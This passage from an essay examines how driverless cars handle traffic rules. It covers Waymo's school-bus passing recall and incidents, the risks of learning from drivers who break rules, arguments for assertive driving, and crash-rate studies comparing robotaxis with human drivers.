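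Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp* reports that Tesla has also promised, in connection with its attempt to win European approval for its driver assistance, that its cars will not exceed speed limits by more than 10 per cent. Such a ceiling is an explicit rule that tolerates a common violation. In a 30 mph zone it would allow 33 mph, which gives the car 21 per cent more kinetic energy in a crash.

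### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, a driverless Waymo in Georgia stopped for such a bus and then drove around it. According to NHTSA, the car passed in front of the bus, close to children getting off, and continued along the other side past the stop arm.

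In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its software includes a courtesy feature written to keep its cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. The feature had caused no known trouble with stopped buses until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and moved off to clear the way.

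Engineers had therefore let a courtesy feature, meant to keep the car from being a nuisance, override a rule that protects children. They wrote that feature themselves, but Waymo doesn't specify whether the new prediction method was also written by hand or learned from training data. The failure appeared when one part of the program changed and another reacted to it, though each part may have looked sensible on its own. Even if the prediction method was learned from data, the failure didn't come simply from copying drivers who ignore stop arms.

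In October, Waymo identified a problem with its cars illegally passing school buses. Between 5 and 17 November it updated their software so that they no longer prioritised getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. In December it issued a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, after considering evidence that included how often human drivers pass buses illegally. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reported that the company also refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend its service in school districts.

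The update didn't end the violations. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was loading children. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what followed. Three human drivers passed the bus. The Waymo sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. Another driver passed before the assistant incorrectly answered "No". The Waymo then passed the bus, and so did the car behind it.

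Five human drivers broke the law in that incident. The autonomous vehicle was the only one that initially obeyed it, until a person gave it bad information. Referring a hard case to a human, as German law sometimes requires, is only as reliable as the human's view of the scene. The software could have been more cautious, for example by keeping the car stopped whenever its sensors suggested that the stop arm was out, whatever the assistant said. But then a mistaken detection could leave the car blocking the road.

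Education Week (2026) reported that the Austin school district had documented 23 illegal passes, some of them after the recall. In November 2026, NHTSA began reviewing whether the fix had worked on 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency told reporters that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said the update was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but schools close for the summer and police don't catch every violation. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the agency also wants to find out what caused the later incidents, so it is too early to blame them all on the original conflict between rules.

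### Learning to drive from people who break the rules

Many companies have moved from planners made mostly of written instructions towards systems that learn much of their driving from data. In Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk, the Tesla engineer Dhaval Shroff describes a planner that chooses a path by learning from millions of examples of human driving.

Learning from drivers can turn a common habit into a fixed policy. If 90 of every 100 recorded drivers roll through a certain stop sign, a system trained to predict what drivers do will put the chance of rolling through at about 90 per cent. A car that always takes the most likely action will then roll through every time, and so will every other car with the same software.

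A car that imitates human drivers by always taking the most likely action will not copy their rare violations. If 5 drivers in 100 run a particular red light, the car will always stop there. Imitation is therefore a more plausible explanation for incomplete stops than for running red lights, which drivers do only occasionally. A learned system might still run a red light because it misperceived the signal or had learned to follow the car in front.

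One remedy is to train only on good driving. Shroff told Isaacson that Tesla used recordings of people who had handled a situation well. Human reviewers graded the videos, and Musk told them to look for what a five-star Uber driver would do. The car therefore learns from people's judgement as well as their conduct. But passengers rate Uber drivers, and they may care more about a quick, smooth ride than about how much room the driver gives cyclists.

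Filtering also works worst on the most common violations. Suppose reviewers see 1,000 of the stop-sign recordings, in which 900 drivers roll through and 100 stop, and they judge 90 per cent of each kind correctly. They will keep 90 of the full stops but also 90 of the rolling ones, so half of the "good" driving in the training data will still be illegal.

Engineers can also add explicit checks, as Waymo does when it validates the trajectories that its learned model generates. A check that rejects any path across a stop line until the car has stopped would keep the car from rolling through the sign, no matter how many drivers in the recordings did so. The check won't work if the car fails to detect the sign, and engineers must still set its priority relative to other rules, which Waymo's engineers got wrong with the school buses.

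### The case for assertive driving

Driverless cars have also been criticised for following traffic rules too strictly. In 2015 the New York Times reported that a Google test car had got stuck at a four-way stop in 2009 because it was waiting for the other drivers to stop completely, and they kept inching forward.

Ten years later, the Wall Street Journal reported that Waymo's robotaxis in San Francisco had started to drive more like local drivers, and that the company wanted them to be more assertive to cope with busy streets. In September 2025, police in nearby San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but couldn't issue a ticket because the car had no driver. These anecdotes can't show how often assertive driving breaks the law or causes danger.

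The safety argument for assertiveness is that other road users need to predict what a car will do. If motorway traffic moves at 66 mph and the limit is 55, a law-abiding car drives 11 mph slower than everyone else. With cars 50 metres apart in each lane, one will catch up with it in its lane about every ten seconds and have to brake or change lanes. Driving at 66 mph would avoid most of these encounters. But the car would have 44 per cent more kinetic energy in a crash, and the driver behind may be only mildly annoyed at having to change lanes.

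The argument is strongest for assertive behaviour that is legal. A car can stop at a four-way junction, wait its turn and then edge forward to show that it intends to go. This solves most of the Google car's problem without a rolling stop. Speeding in a school zone because other drivers do is much harder to justify, since children bear most of the risk that comes with the smoother traffic.

Predictability also depends on how many cars behave the same way. A single robotaxi that stops fully at every stop sign may surprise the driver behind it, but if a third of the cars in a city do it, drivers will probably come to expect it. Companies with large fleets can change local driving habits, so they shouldn't assume their cars have to follow them.

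Even a car that obeys the speed limit can drive too assertively. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The company reported minor injuries. NHTSA noted that it was drop-off time and that other children and a crossing guard were nearby. The posted limit alone can't establish whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly.

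### How often robotaxis crash

A company whose cars sometimes pass school buses illegally can still have a good crash record. The most detailed peer-reviewed comparison so far is by Kristofer Kusano and his colleagues at Waymo, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It compares 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human at the wheel with human driving on ordinary streets in the same cities. The researchers used crash records adjusted for minor crashes that nobody reports to the police.

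Kusano and colleagues studied eleven types of crash. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), they found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and single-vehicle injury crashes also fell significantly. Waymo's published figures from the study include 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists. These results show no sign of the outcome Patrick Lin worried about, in which cars become safer for the people inside at the expense of cyclists.

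Insurance data are consistent with this. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers in general. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have modern safety aids, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent, so these aids evidently account for little of the difference. But liability claims mostly cover crashes for which someone holds the car responsible, so a car that avoided blame could have few claims without doing much to avoid crashes.

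The measured benefit also depends on which crashes researchers count. In an earlier study of 7.1 million miles, Kusano's team found 80 per cent fewer crashes with a reported injury but only 55 per cent fewer crashes reported to the police.

The mix of crashes can also mislead if the number of crashes is ignored. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, 20 of which involve being hit from behind, and robotaxis have 24 over the same distance, including 12 of that type. Robotaxis are hit from behind 40 per cent less often, but these crashes make up 50 per cent of their total, compared with 20 per cent for human drivers. The larger share could be mistaken for evidence that rule-abiding cars confuse people.

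The 2025 study warrants caution because Waymo employees wrote it and had to estimate how many human crashes go unreported. Beating the average driver is also easier than matching a careful and competent one. Waymo chooses where it operates, and its results provide little evidence about snow-covered roads or other companies' cars.

The study also can't show much about deaths, because at the 2013 American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, human drivers would average only about 0.6 deaths over 56.7 million miles. Waymo passed 200 million miles in February 2026, still short of the roughly 300 million without a fatal crash that Goodall thought necessary.

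Past safety is also an imperfect guide to how safe the next version of the software will be. Waymo had driven 100 million miles by July 2025, so every mile in the study came before the August release that caused its cars to pass school buses.

The evidence is strong that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average human drivers do in the places where they operate. That is a moral achievement, but it doesn't show that the cars make the right trade-offs. Most of the gain could come from staying sober and alert, which makes nobody worse off. A car could have an excellent crash record and still make cyclists bear too much of the remaining risk to save its passengers a few seconds. Crash figures also omit close passes that frighten cyclists without touching them, and the 12 school bus violations for which Waymo had received citations by the time of its recall.
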